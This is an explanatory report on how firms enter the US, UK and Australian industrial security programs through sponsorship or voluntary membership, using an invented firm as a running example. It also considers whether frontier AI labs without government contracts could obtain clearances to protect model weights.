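# Contract sponsorship and voluntary membership as routes into industrial security programs

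## What it means for a firm to enter an industrial security program

An industrial security program is a government scheme that vets private firms for access to classified information and oversees how they protect it. A shipbuilder, a satellite maker and a three-person software company may each have to join one before a government will share classified information with them.

"Classified" is a legal category. Under the main US rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), it covers information that the government designates as needing protection from unauthorized disclosure in the interest of national security. A drug company's formulas may be worth billions and still be unclassified, because no government has designated them. Governments also grade classified information, with Secret and Top Secret as the upper grades, and the grade determines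 how strictly a holder must protect it.

Private firms handle such material because they do much of the state's work. *Industrial Security* (2018), a UK government guide for departments, stated that companies had traditionally done a significant share of government work under contract and that this share was rising. In Australia, the Department of Defence had 16,503 active contracts worth A$202.4 billion in March 2021, according to the Australian National Audit Office. Much of this work doesn't require secret information, but some can't be done without it. For example, an engineer needs to know how loud a submarine is to make it quieter. The US program is based on the principle that secrets shared with a contractor should get protection equivalent to what they had inside the government.

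### Four parts of participation

When people in the field call a firm "cleared" or "in the program", they may mean any of four arrangements, and a firm can have some of them without the others. Larkfield Acoustics, an invented company, has forty employees and writes software that detects machinery faults from noise. The US Navy wants it to analyse submarine recordings that are classified Secret.

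Larkfield first needs eligibility for access, which is a decision about the company as a legal body. US rules call this an entity eligibility determination, but most people call it a facility clearance, or FCL. The common name is misleading because officials mainly examine who owns and runs the firm. They check that Larkfield is a US company located in the United States, that it has a lawful record, and that its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of watching for insider threats can all hold personal clearances. They also assess foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), the degree to which foreign persons or states can direct the firm. According to an official briefing cited in Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide for employers, the clearance attaches to the company's ownership and control, not to any site or building.

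A company's clearance does not cover its employees, so the engineers who will listen to the recordings need vetting too. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets and inspects US contractors, says in its *FAQs* that a person may see classified information only with a personal clearance at the right level and a need to know the material. If three Larkfield engineers get clearances, the other thirty-odd staff still may not see the project's classified material.

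Suppose the three engineers do all their listening in a Navy building. Larkfield is now eligible for access and has cleared staff working on Secret material, but it may not keep any recordings at its own office. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* allows a contractor to store classified material only if it has both an eligibility determination and an approved safeguarding capability. Approving that capability is a separate decision about whether the firm can protect material on its premises. Officials would have to make that decision if the Navy later wanted the recordings analysed at Larkfield's office.

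Larkfield's position is ordinary. Jones reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted roughly 5,000 US facilities with no classified material on site, about 40% of the program. The UK clearance, by contrast, is for firms that hold or work on secret material at their own premises. A British Larkfield whose engineers worked only on government premises would not need one, though its engineers would still need vetting.

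A cleared firm is subject to inspection and reporting for as long as it holds its clearance. US officials decide how often to review the firm's security, and they sometimes arrive without notice. They check that the firm has given access to as few employees as the work allows, and they may look inside containers that are not approved for classified storage, with someone from the firm present. A firm can lose its eligibility if the result is bad enough. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that this work involved over 4,600 security reviews, more than 800 documented violations, over 470 staff and more than $160 million in spending in fiscal year 2025. According to Jones, the reviews reach only about half of the 9,370 facilities that are due an assessment every year. Australian members must file an annual security report and notify the Australian Department of Defence within 14 days of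 a change in their security officers.

### The three programs

President George H. W. Bush created the United States' National Industrial Security Program with *Executive Order 12829* (1993, National Archives text), partly to replace overlapping requirements with a single program across the executive branch. The Secretary of Defense runs it as "executive agent", and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does the daily work. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Director of National Intelligence hold authority over certain programs or kinds of information.

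The United Kingdom has the Facility Security Clearance (FSC), called List X in older documents. Each government department clears and inspects its own suppliers. For defence contracts, a Ministry of Defence unit does this, as described in the ministry's *Industry Security Assurance Centre*.

The Australian Department of Defence runs the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP), which has been in its written policy since at least 1978. Until April 2019, a firm needed a Defence contract before it could apply. Since then, any Australian entity that meets the eligibility conditions has been able to apply for membership at one of four levels.

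### Sponsorship and membership

The American and British programs admit firms by sponsorship. A government body or a firm that already holds a clearance asks for the company to be cleared and states why it needs access. Britain also accepts requests from foreign governments with which it has a security agreement, and from international organisations such as NATO. The company cannot start the process itself, even if its offices are well guarded.

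Australia admits firms by membership. A company applies on its own behalf, shows that it meets the conditions, and keeps its status by continuing to meet them. Membership is voluntary in the sense that a firm may join without being told to, but the Australian Department of Defence requires it for some kinds of work and some contracts. American firms also choose whether to seek classified business. The two routes differ in who may start the process and in whether someone outside the firm has to vouch for its need to enter the program.

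The most basic reason for a state to insist on a sponsor is need-to-know. Each additional holder of a secret could leak it, so a government that limits access person by person has good reason to limit it firm by firm. The office that owns the secret can also judge better than the company whether the company needs it, since the company has not seen it. A stated need also helps officials decide when access should end. In the United States, they terminate a firm's eligibility once it no longer needs access, which would be hard to do if no one had recorded a need.

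Vetting capacity is also limited. Jones reports, from the agency's newsletter, that DCSA handles some 1,500 to 1,700 clearance packages a year and sends back 67% of them as incomplete, even though sponsors screen who gets to apply. Australia gives a rough idea of what happens without that screening. The National Audit Office found that between April 2019, when DISP opened, and June 2021, Defence received 1,267 applications, granted membership to 657 firms and still had 591 waiting. Processing took 6.6 months on average up to January 2021. Of the firms in the queue, 237 already held active Defence contracts, and 153 of those were supporting a current military operation.

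Those figures are decent evidence that open entry can crowd out the firms a defence ministry most needs to vet, but they do not isolate its effect. Defence had also told existing members to reapply under the new rules, so some of the firms in the queue were already members. The auditors blamed the problem on inadequate preparation for both changes. After Defence added staff and reorganised the work, the number of contract holders without membership fell from 510 in January 2021 to 237 in June. A better-resourced program might have introduced open entry with much less trouble.

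Third, if firms could get a clearance just by asking, some would want one only as an official sign that the government trusts them. The United States and Britain, which both require sponsorship, restrict that use. An American contractor may not use its clearance for advertising or promotion. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance* (2024), a British supplier may disclose its clearance only to government personnel and other cleared suppliers, and the clearance gives it no preference in a tender. Britain limits disclosure to avoid drawing attention to sites that hold secrets, not to prevent promotion, and it denies cleared firms a preference to guard against legal challenges from competitors. These rules do not depend on sponsorship, but sponsorship makes them easier to uphold by keeping out firms that want the status and have no use for the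 access.

Australia dropped the contract requirement mostly because of the problems it caused suppliers. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Industry Security Program* (2019), a slide deck with speaker notes from May 2019, described the old arrangement as a "catch 22" because a firm could not win a contract without membership or get membership without a contract. This shut out small and medium-sized companies in particular. Large companies complained that they had to manage a separate membership for each contract. Defence also struggled to see the risks across its supply chain and had no single standard to cite when allied governments asked how secure Australian firms were.

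Officials hoped the change would create a wider pool of suppliers that had done their security work in advance. In the Australian Department of Defence's announcement, *Major reform to Defence Industry Security Program* (2019), Linda Reynolds, then Minister for Defence Industry, spoke of firms becoming "Defence-ready" and called membership an "essential stepping-stone" to competitive bids. This is close to the opposite of the British position on tendering. The reform also set minimum cyber security standards for the company networks that members use to deal with Defence, including networks that carry nothing classified. A program that assesses firms only after they have won classified work has little chance to improve their security before then.

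It is less clear how far the catch-22 applies to sponsorship in general. Under the old Australian rule, a firm needed a current contract. American sponsors can put a firm forward while it is still competing for a contract, if it needs to see classified material to bid. British firms can usually bid without a clearance and obtain one before the award. Sponsorship therefore need not keep newcomers out of defence work, though it does exclude firms that no government office or cleared company has a reason to sponsor.

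### Model weights and the lab without a contract

Some firms of that kind now hold assets that a foreign intelligence service would want. Frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are one example. A lab's central asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Weights are expensive to produce through training, but they are stored as files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training.

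Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, described the harms of theft beyond the lost investment. A thief can remove the safety training that the developer added before release, and the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what. The weights sit mostly in data centres, though at the time some labs still kept copies on researchers' own machines. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on the problem, also warned that training methods could be stolen. These may be harder to guard because a valuable idea can fit in a few lines of code.

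She measured the labs against a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A system at the first level can resist amateurs, one at the third can resist criminal syndicates or insiders, and one at the fifth could resist a state that had made it a priority target. In May 2025 she estimated that most frontier labs were finishing the second level and moving into the third, with a few perhaps attempting parts of the fourth. This was one specialist's informal judgment, and the labs have had time to improve since, but it implies a large gap between the attackers the labs could resist and those who might target them.

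Governments built industrial security programs to protect valuable information in private hands from foreign spies, but the programs start from a firm's need to see a government secret. A lab that sells only to businesses and the public may not need any such secret, in which case no agency or cleared contractor has grounds to sponsor it. The lab's weights are its own property and are not classified unless a government classifies them. Membership on the Australian model seems to remove the first obstacle, the lack of a sponsor, because a firm can at least apply.

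For a lab with no government contract, the first question is whether it can enter a program, and by which route. The second is what it would gain, since eligibility, cleared staff and permission to store material are separate, and a lab might obtain one without the others. The third is whether the program would protect the government's information, the lab's weights, or both.

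## Sponsorship in the United States and what counts as a contract

In practice, a firm without a classified contract generally cannot enter the American industrial security program, and the rule is often summarized that way. The regulations are worded more broadly, however, which matters to any firm that works with the government without selling to it.

The rules are in two parts of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 2004 governs agencies, and part 117 is the operating manual that contractors must follow. Under section 117.9, a firm cannot apply for itself. It must be sponsored by either a cleared contractor or a government contracting activity, which is an agency office with authority to buy goods and services. The sponsor can act at any point in the "contracting or agreement life cycle" where the firm needs access to classified information to take part. This includes the solicitation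 phase, when an agency has asked for bids but has not yet chosen a winner.

The firm must also need the access for a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign government, and officials must find that the access is consistent with US national security interests. The firm's own interest in the information is not enough, so Larkfield Acoustics, the invented software company, could not get a clearance under section 117.9 just because it wanted to read classified reports on the hackers attacking it. A separate program for critical infrastructure does share such reports with private firms.

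The words "classified contract" appear mostly in the guidance officials use to apply the sponsorship and need provisions, and neither provision contains them.

### From request to decision

A sponsor starts by filling in an online form in DCSA's record system. According to DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request* (2020), a guide for sponsors, the form covers the company, the contract, the level of clearance and any need to store classified material. The sponsor must attach a justification, typically a DD Form 254, on which a contracting office sets out what classified information the work involves and where the contractor will handle it. DCSA staff then check that the need is real. They will probably contact the government office behind the contract and may reject the request if they cannot reach anyone there promptly.

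A cleared company that sponsors a subcontractor may also need written permission from its government customer. *New Facility Clearance Sponsorship*, a pamphlet from the Defense Security Service, which became part of DCSA in 2019, required this permission for intelligence, NATO, communications security and certain nuclear weapons information. Jones still lists a missing authorization among the common reasons for rejection.

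If DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it sends the company a welcome email and starts counting days, including weekends and holidays. *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI* (Kitzman, 2025), a briefing by a DCSA vetting official, includes a roadmap of the deadlines. The company must upload its legal documents and forms by day 20, and its key managers must submit their requests for personal clearances by day 45.

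DCSA then examines how the company is organised and who controls it. The security officer and the insider-threat official must be US citizens and employees of the company. DCSA can also require clearances for other managers, or let the company formally exclude them from classified information. The engineers Larkfield needs for its bid can be vetted at the same time, but the company's clearance does not depend on theirs. If a subsidiary will do all the classified work, DCSA may exclude the parent company instead of clearing it. According to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's primer, some companies create subsidiaries solely for government business and design them for classified work.

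At the same time, DCSA reviews the company for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A foreign interest's power over the company matters, even if unused, when it could expose classified information or harm the performance of certain contracts. DCSA considers factors such as the size of the foreign stake, whether a foreign government is behind it and how sensitive the information would be. It can then find the company ineligible, allow access for one narrow purpose, or accept measures that reduce the risk.

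This may be the slowest part for a company with international investors. The *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), which the research organisation MITRE prepared for the Defense Department, found that FOCI review and mitigation commonly took 40 weeks or more. The minutes of a March 2026 meeting of the program's advisory committee (NISPPAC, 2026) record industry representatives' complaint that a question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that answering it took months of internal work.

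DCSA may, at its sole discretion, grant an interim clearance while the full investigations continue. It will withdraw the interim clearance if the company can't or won't meet the requirements for a final one. A final clearance stays in effect until DCSA terminates or revokes it. GAO considers a contractor to have officially entered the program when DCSA grants its clearance, so a firm with an accepted sponsor but no clearance is still outside the program.

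Jones found no published figure from DCSA, GAO or the budget documents for how long the process takes on average, and DCSA declines to give a timeline. The waits for personal clearances offer a rough guide, since the key managers need them. In September 2026 the news site ClearanceJobs reported that industry applicants were waiting 197 days for an initial Secret clearance and 243 days for Top Secret.

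DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) reports that the agency rejected 53% of sponsorship packages, which come from the sponsor, and 70% of clearance packages, which come from the company. The agency wanted to reduce both rates to about 15%. The Defense Security Service had earlier reported receiving about 80 sponsorship requests a week and rejecting a third of them. Jones's more recent figure of 67% for clearance packages suggests that the company's side of the process has barely improved.

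These rates overstate how many firms DCSA finally turns away, because packages can be resubmitted. In the 2023 figures, the average sponsorship package went through the process 1.93 times and the average clearance package 2.5 times. Under the procedures DCSA introduced that year, it returns a faulty package with a list of corrections and a deadline. A sponsor that resubmits its package with the same faults must submit a new request. A company that does the same with its clearance package must submit a new one but keeps its sponsor. The reasons officials give for rejections are mostly clerical, such as wrong addresses and forms that contradict each other. The rates therefore can't show how often DCSA refuses a sponsor because its arrangement with the firm isn't a contract.

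### Whether an agreement can take the place of a contract

Part 2004 of the Code of Federal Regulations broadly defines "contracts or agreements" as "any type of arrangement between an agency and an entity", or between two agencies. Its examples include licenses, memoranda of understanding, programs, projects and "other legitimate U.S. or foreign government requirements". The program also applies to licensees and holders of government grants, even if they never sell the government anything.

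This definition formally applies only to part 2004, while contractors follow part 117, but "agreement" probably has the same meaning in both. The two sponsorship provisions use almost the same words, including the phrase about the life cycle of a contract or agreement, and section 117.9 refers readers to part 2004 on several points. Both parts also regulate the same program, so it would be strange if the same memorandum counted as an "agreement" for an agency but not for a contractor.

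Section 117.9 is stricter for joint ventures, which must have won a classified contract or have a sponsor ahead of an award for which they have bid. This is some evidence that the drafters were thinking mainly about procurement. The general rule does not require a contract or a bid, and the joint venture provision suggests that the drafters would have written that requirement into it if they had wanted one.

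Even under the broad definition, an agreement can be the basis for a clearance only if the firm needs classified information to carry it out. Under part 2004, the agency must include security requirements in each agreement that involves access to such information. It must also attach a specification that identifies the level of classification, where the firm will see or store the information, and which officials can answer questions about it. If the Navy and Larkfield signed a memorandum promising to "cooperate on acoustic research", it would count as an agreement under the regulation but would not provide a basis for a clearance. It would provide one if it called for Larkfield's engineers to study Secret recordings and the Navy attached the specification.

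DCSA's own descriptions are narrower. Under its 2020 guide, reviewers confirm a need for access "in the performance of work on a classified contract", and Kitzman used nearly the same words in 2025. An older official document, *Facility Security Clearance Process FAQs*, was stricter, allowing a request only when there was "a definite, classified procurement need". A sponsor who read only these would conclude that a research agreement could not support a request.

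The Defense Security Service pamphlet, by contrast, includes a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) among its examples of an acceptable justification, along with the DD Form 254, a statement of work and a request for proposals. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. So the office that processed clearances was at one time willing to accept an arrangement that was not a purchase. DCSA's 2020 guide also leaves room for other justifications, because it requires one "such as" a DD Form 254. Officials may be using "classified contract" as shorthand for any arrangement that involves classified work.

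The text supports the broad reading. There must be a government requirement for access, and a procurement contract is the usual way to prove it. In practice, the process favours procurement because the online form asks for contract details and the usual justification is a contracting document. A sponsor with a classified research agreement has a good legal argument and an old official precedent, but will probably face questions from reviewers who mostly see procurement contracts.

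MITRE's researchers identified 74 problems with security in defence acquisition and concluded that gaps in law or basic policy rarely caused them. They reported that agencies were often unwilling to sponsor companies or did not understand how. The study's count of 6,734 participants includes more than 6,600 companies that service providers and industry councils represented. The researchers collected data from 105 organisations, many of which would gain from easier entry. But these organisations complained mainly about how officials apply the rules, and the gap between the regulations and DCSA's guidance is an example of that problem.

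### Firms at the edge of the rule

Suppose Larkfield is bidding on the Navy's submarine work but has no contract yet. If bidders must hear classified samples to price the job, the Navy may sponsor Larkfield during the competition. DCSA's 2020 guide requires the contracting office to approve such early access in writing, and DCSA's *How to become a cleared facility* (2022) requires a "bona fide need" in the bid process. If bidders can manage with unclassified documents, Larkfield has to wait. The Defense Security Service listed sponsorship requests in such cases among those it most often rejected.

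A bidder that qualifies may still not be cleared in time. Part 2004 requires agencies to allow enough time for clearances in each phase, but MITRE found that they rarely issued a DD Form 254 with a solicitation or while firms were preparing proposals. An agency may award the contract before DCSA has decided, but the firm can then start only on the unclassified portions. If DCSA takes too long through no fault of the firm, the agency may ask DCSA to continue processing the clearance so that the firm qualifies for future classified work with any agency. This comes close to clearing a firm in advance, but DCSA must terminate the clearance if the firm then receives no contract or agreement that requires access.

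The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, plans to offer startups low-cost prototype contracts in selected fields, Vincent (2026) reported in September in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*. A company would share something like a product roadmap, and the unit would put the company through the clearance process. If DCSA approved the company, the unit would hold the company's clearance for more than a year. The company could then join classified discussions about what the military needs before winning any major contract.

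This is still sponsorship under a contract, but the order of events has changed. The Navy would sponsor Larkfield because it had classified work for the company to do, whereas the Defense Innovation Unit would write a small contract largely so that a company could get a clearance and find out what work there was. If DCSA accepts that as a legitimate requirement, a contract with very little in it can still count. DCSA's chief operating officer said that a faster process for such startups had cut the time to get a clearance by a factor of five to six. Without a published average, it is hard to convert that into days.

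Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, cautioned companies that access to the new Secure Space Network of shared classified premises does not by itself qualify them to see classified information.

A company whose only link to the government is a research agreement has a weaker case for sponsorship than a bidder, but it may still qualify. The work its scientists will do matters more than the agreement's title. If a CRADA gives them access only to a government laboratory's unclassified equipment, they do not need classified information and the laboratory has no ground to sponsor their company. If the joint work requires classified test results, the agreement meets the definition in part 2004 and resembles the justification that the Defense Security Service accepted. The laboratory would strengthen its case by preparing a full classification specification, as it would for a contract.

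For a one-off need, section 117.9 provides a limited determination, which covers "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance" and only the sponsoring office's classified information. "Circumstance" is the broadest of these terms. It could plausibly cover a short series of classified briefings on one threat, with no purchase or continuing project, although neither regulation gives an example.

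The conditions for a limited determination are demanding, however. The sponsoring office must describe a compelling need, explain why the clearance should be limited and formally accept the risk. The firm must meet all the ordinary requirements for ownership, managers and conduct. DCSA will confirm the determination only to the office that asked for it, so the firm can't use it to obtain another agency's secrets. DCSA also doesn't have to offer the option, because the regulations let each overseeing agency decide whether to allow such requests. A limited determination can therefore meet a narrow need, but it does little for a firm that no office will sponsor.

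A foreign government can also sponsor a company, because part 2004 allows it to act as a government contracting activity. If the Royal Navy wanted Larkfield to analyse the navy's classified recordings, that work could establish the need for access. The US government would still make the decision. Larkfield would have to be a US company located in the United States, and DCSA would have to find that the access served, or at least did not conflict with, US national security interests. British sponsorship would not exempt Larkfield from a FOCI review if a British fund owned half its shares.

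American regulations accept agreements that are not purchases, but they rely on government contracting activities to sponsor the companies that sign them. An office qualifies as a government contracting activity only if the head of its agency has given it "broad authority regarding acquisition functions". Suppose a team at the Department of Commerce studies underwater noise, buys nothing and wants to show Larkfield a classified report. An arrangement between the department and Larkfield could count as an agreement, but the team could not sponsor the company on its own authority. It would have to persuade an office with acquisition authority to do so, or find a cleared contractor with a suitable role in the project.

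Commerce also depends on the Defense Department for the clearance, because it does not oversee industrial security itself. It must sign an agreement with the Defense Department before it releases classified information to a firm. GAO counted 35 agencies outside the department that DCSA serves in this way, so the arrangement is routine. But the Commerce team needs its own acquisition officials to request the clearance and the Defense Department to approve it. The Department of Energy has a shorter path because it can both sponsor a firm and decide whether to clear it.

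### When the need ends

A clearance has no fixed expiry date, but it depends on a continuing need. Once Larkfield finishes the Navy's work and has no other reason to see classified information, DCSA can end its status by administrative termination. Under Section 117.9, the agency "may" do this after consulting the contracting offices concerned. Part 2004 is firmer, providing that the responsible agency "terminates" the status when the need is gone. The company can also ask for termination. It must return any classified material or dispose of it as instructed, unless the contracting office gives written permission to keep some of it for a particular purpose.

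A firm with perfect security can lose its clearance through administrative termination when its last project ends, but a firm with several projects keeps its clearance until none of them needs it. This termination is not a punishment. DCSA uses revocation for a firm that is unable or unwilling to protect classified information. It can also invalidate a clearance, which stops the firm from bidding on or winning new classified work but allows existing work to continue if the contracting office agrees.

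This makes an American clearance hard to keep as a long-term credential. A company could spend most of a year on FOCI measures, complete a six-month research project and then lose the clearance it had reorganised itself to get. The Defense Innovation Unit's plan would reduce the problem by holding clearances for longer than a single project might justify. MITRE recommended requiring a full new investigation of firms and employees only after a break of five years. That should make it easier for a firm to return, but it would still need a new reason for access.

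Officials were revising the program in 2026. At the March advisory committee meeting, the Defense Department announced that a new two-volume manual was about to go out for review, and DCSA reported that it had drafted a new clearance handbook to reduce rejected sponsorships. Industry members were preparing proposals for a wider overhaul called "NISP 2.0". The July 2026 text of section 117.9 still contained the sponsorship rule, and the June text of part 2004 still contained the broad definition of agreements. MITRE's proposals on entry would have agencies sponsor more small and unconventional firms directly, and would let a few of a firm's experts read classified solicitations before it had a sponsor, though the firm would still need a sponsor to get its clearance.

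## Sponsorship in the United Kingdom

The British program also requires a sponsor, but its procedure is more explicitly based on a contract than the American regulations, which allow almost any arrangement between an agency and a firm. The main text is the Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2023), now in version 1.4 of March 2024. The ministry's running list, *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), last updated on 2 December 2026, still includes the 2023 notice on this policy and no replacement.

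The sponsor, called the "contracting authority" in paragraph 2.1, is usually the body that wants the work done. It can be a UK government department or agency, an allied government, an international organisation, or a cleared supplier that wants to subcontract classified work and has the government authority's agreement.

### A clearance for a site

The British clearance covers both the company and its storage of classified material, which American officials decide on separately. A firm needs it to hold material classified Secret or above on its own premises, or Confidential or above if the material comes from an international partner. Each clearance covers one site, so a British version of Larkfield Acoustics that kept Secret recordings at offices in Bristol and Plymouth would need two.

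Officials still examine the company behind the site. It must be registered at Companies House, and at least half of its board must be British nationals who legally reside in the UK. If the board is evenly split, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry may insist on a British majority where the work concerns critical national infrastructure or the site will hold a lot of classified material.

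A foreign-owned company can qualify if at least half of its UK board is British, the same minimum that applies to other companies. Officials then review the owner's influence case by case, considering factors such as any record of espionage against Britain and the sensitivity of the material. A cleared supplier must report any deal that would raise a foreign stake to 5% or more.

The Ministry of Defence's Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) accredits sites for the ministry's contracts and those of international defence organisations. Each British department accredits its own suppliers, so Britain has no equivalent of DCSA's service to civilian agencies. A firm that works for a civilian department therefore depends on that department being able to assess its site or find another body to do so. The ministry wrote its policy for defence suppliers, to supplement a security standard that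 all departments share, so a civilian department might run the process differently.

### From first discussions to clearance

Suppose the Royal Navy wants Larkfield, a British company, to analyse Secret submarine recordings at its Bristol office. The navy's project team may need to discuss the job before it can write an invitation to tender. Although Larkfield has no contract, bid or clearance at this stage, the team can lawfully show the company's engineers Secret information at a ministry site if they have passed the appropriate personal checks. The team must sponsor any national security vetting the engineers need, and it may not send Secret material to Bristol. It must also warn the engineers that the Official Secrets Act and the National Security Act cover what they hear, and that the ministry may end the talks without explanation.

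The team then chooses whom to invite to tender. If bidders must hold Secret material on their own premises to prepare a bid, an uncleared firm needs a provisional clearance before the team releases the invitation. ISAC consults other organisations about the company, and it may inspect the premises if the team asks. The required standard of physical security depends on how much risk the team will accept for that tender.

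In most instances, a company does not need clearance before it starts bidding, according to *Defence*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question (Sandher-Jones, 2026). If Larkfield can prepare its bid without keeping secret material in Bristol, the team may invite it to tender without clearance. The tender documents must state that Larkfield will not get the contract unless ISAC clears the site.

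If Larkfield wins, it fills in a form about its ownership, directors and contracts. ISAC checks Larkfield's competence and reliability, and an adviser reviews the site and tells the company what to improve. Larkfield pays no fee for the accreditation, but it pays for new locks, alarms or walls. Once the work is complete, ISAC confirms in writing that the site has clearance and informs the local police. If ISAC refuses, it may be unable to give Larkfield the reason, and the navy must choose another bidder or run the tender again.

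The navy may not award the contract until ISAC has granted the full clearance. This rule is stricter than the American one, and it means a new British supplier has a full clearance, if only briefly, before it has a contract.

After the contract is signed and before any Secret work starts, the adviser visits again, briefs the people responsible for security and assesses the specific threats to the site, which may lead to further controls. ISAC then visits every two years if the site holds Secret material and every year if it holds Top Secret. It repeats the company checks whenever the ownership or executive board changes. When the work ends, the navy must make sure the material is removed or destroyed and tell ISAC that Larkfield is no longer doing classified work.

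A firm can also start the clearance process as another supplier's partner. The Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026) covers "collaboration", in which a defence supplier needs to give classified material to a company with which it has no formal subcontract. A shipbuilder that wanted another company on its team for a submarine bid could send the navy's project team a form that requests approval and starts the clearance procedure. The form includes an option for "collaboration discussions", and the shipbuilder could send it during the tender, before the contract was awarded.

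Larkfield would need a full clearance, not just a provisional one, before the shipbuilder could give it Secret material. The collaboration must also support a ministry programme, and the project team must approve it. But Larkfield could be cleared without a contract or subcontract.

### Why clearance gives no market advantage

The ministry's ban on preferring cleared firms also applies when contracting authorities draw up a shortlist before the tender. Dstl, the ministry's science and technology laboratory, follows the same rule and starts sponsoring a site only after it has selected the supplier.

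The limits on disclosure extend to advertisements, exhibitions and job notices. The fact that a site is cleared is Official-Sensitive, a marking for information in the lowest British classification that needs extra care. A company entering the King's Awards for Enterprise, a national business prize, must have its contracting authority approve any submission that might touch on security. A buyer who needs to know whether a supplier is cleared asks ISAC.

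A cleared firm probably still has some practical advantage. It has already paid for its security, while an uncleared rival must include the cost in its bid and may delay the award while ISAC assesses its site. Under the policy, any Secret material that bidders need during a tender should also preferably be at approved or cleared locations. None of this breaks the rule on shortlists, but a project team in a hurry could easily find a cleared supplier more attractive.

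### A lab with only a memorandum of understanding

Suppose a government department responsible for AI has signed a memorandum of understanding with a frontier lab but buys nothing from it. The department wants to know whether the lab's newest model could help someone carry out an attack described in a Secret intelligence report. The lab will not let the model's weights leave its data centre, so the department would have to send its test questions, which are also Secret, to the lab. Could the department sponsor the lab for a clearance?

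The British policies do not address this case, so any answer is an inference from their wording. The eligibility test is the most favourable part, because it requires "a legitimate reason to safeguard assets classified above OFFICIAL on their own premises" and does not mention a contract. A government safety test that can run only on the lab's computers seems to be a legitimate reason. The lab's wish to protect its weights would not be one, since the weights are not classified.

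The department also looks like a permissible sponsor. Paragraph 2.1 includes any UK department or agency. The UK government's *Guidance 1.6*, which applies across government, counts central government authorities as contracting authorities. It defines a contractor as a person or body "with the capacity to enter into a contract" with the government, which would include a lab that had not yet signed a contract. The collaboration rule adds a little support, because under it the ministry will clear a company without its own contract when a classified programme needs it.

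The procedure around the eligibility test, however, suggests that a supplier needs a contract or the prospect of one. Paragraph 1.1 of the UK Ministry of Defence's policy describes suppliers that "hold contracts" requiring them to safeguard classified assets, and every later stage leads towards a contract award. The ministry's web page for suppliers lists "a contract at SECRET" or above as a key requirement for clearance. A new supplier must have its clearance before the ministry will award the contract, so this requirement must also cover contracts that are about to be awarded. A lab with only a memorandum neither holds a contract nor is about to be awarded one.

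According to the Industry Security Assurance Centre's guide for applicants, *Industry Personnel Security Assurance*, full assurance, which includes site clearance, is only for organisations with "a contractual obligation to store classified material at their facility". British memoranda of understanding are usually not legally binding, so most would not create a contractual obligation.

The emphasis on contracts is practical, because they give the ministry a way to enforce security obligations. The ministry tells a supplier which parts of the work are classified in a security aspects letter, issued with a tender or contract. The supplier's special obligations take legal effect only once it has that notice in writing. The Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026) describes the letter as a way to protect classified assets that companies handle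 under contract. If a contractor is careless, the ministry can impose contractual penalties or end the contract. A department with a non-binding memorandum would have neither remedy, though it could still rely on the criminal law, as the ministry already does in preliminary discussions with firms that have no contract.

A memorandum alone would probably not be enough, at least if the department followed the defence procedure. One could argue that it meets the eligibility criteria, but officials would have to depart from nearly all the guidance on applying them. The department could avoid the problem by signing a small contract for the test itself, with a security aspects letter attached, much like the Defense Innovation Unit's plan for American startups. The eligibility criteria set no minimum contract value.

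The department would then have to find someone to accredit the site. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that "a number of" other departments may award clearances, which suggests that not all departments do. A department with no experience of this work might ask ISAC for help. The Government Security Group's *GSeC 3 Year Plan* (2025) lists ISAC among five centres the government created to provide shared security services to large and small public bodies. But the ministry's policy gives ISAC responsibility only for defence contracts, so it is uncertain whether ISAC would take on a lab for a civilian department.

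The lab's legal structure could also be an obstacle. An American lab's British subsidiary would have to meet the rule on British directors and satisfy officials that its parent could not misuse its control. The data centre would need to be in the UK too, since the British policy covers companies operating there. A lab that runs its models only on American servers could not meet this requirement by getting its London office cleared.

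### Vetting the lab's staff

The department could avoid clearing a site if the lab's researchers studied the Secret report in a government building. The researchers would need national security vetting but cannot apply for it themselves. UK Security Vetting's guide for sponsors, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, explains that the agency returns any application from anyone without a valid sponsor account. Each account must have approval from a department's security authority or, if the sponsor works for a cleared contractor, from the site security controller.

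A company can gain the power to sponsor its own staff through Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA). ISAC assesses how well the company manages its vetted employees, including whether it watches for insider threats and reports changes in employees' circumstances. The company need not hold classified material on its premises, so IPSA suits companies whose staff work at government sites.

The conditions for entry still exclude most labs without defence work. Under the UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021), a firm must have at least 20 vetted people or expect to within three years. It must also have an existing contract with the Ministry of Defence or its equivalent abroad, with a subcontractor in their supply chains, or with an international defence organisation such as NATO. Neither a memorandum with a civilian department nor an ordinary civilian contract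 would meet this condition. ISAC may refuse or withdraw the status, and the firm has no right of appeal.

This creates a further difficulty for site clearance, because the IPSA policy requires every contractor that undertakes site clearance to undertake IPSA too. Taken literally, the two rules would exclude any firm seeking its first defence contract, since it must clear its site before the award but needs an existing contract for IPSA. ISAC presumably accepts the contract that the firm is about to sign, although the policy does not provide for this. That would not help a lab with a contract from the AI department, because its contract would never be a defence one. The department would have to assess the lab's personnel security itself, or ISAC would have to make an exception.

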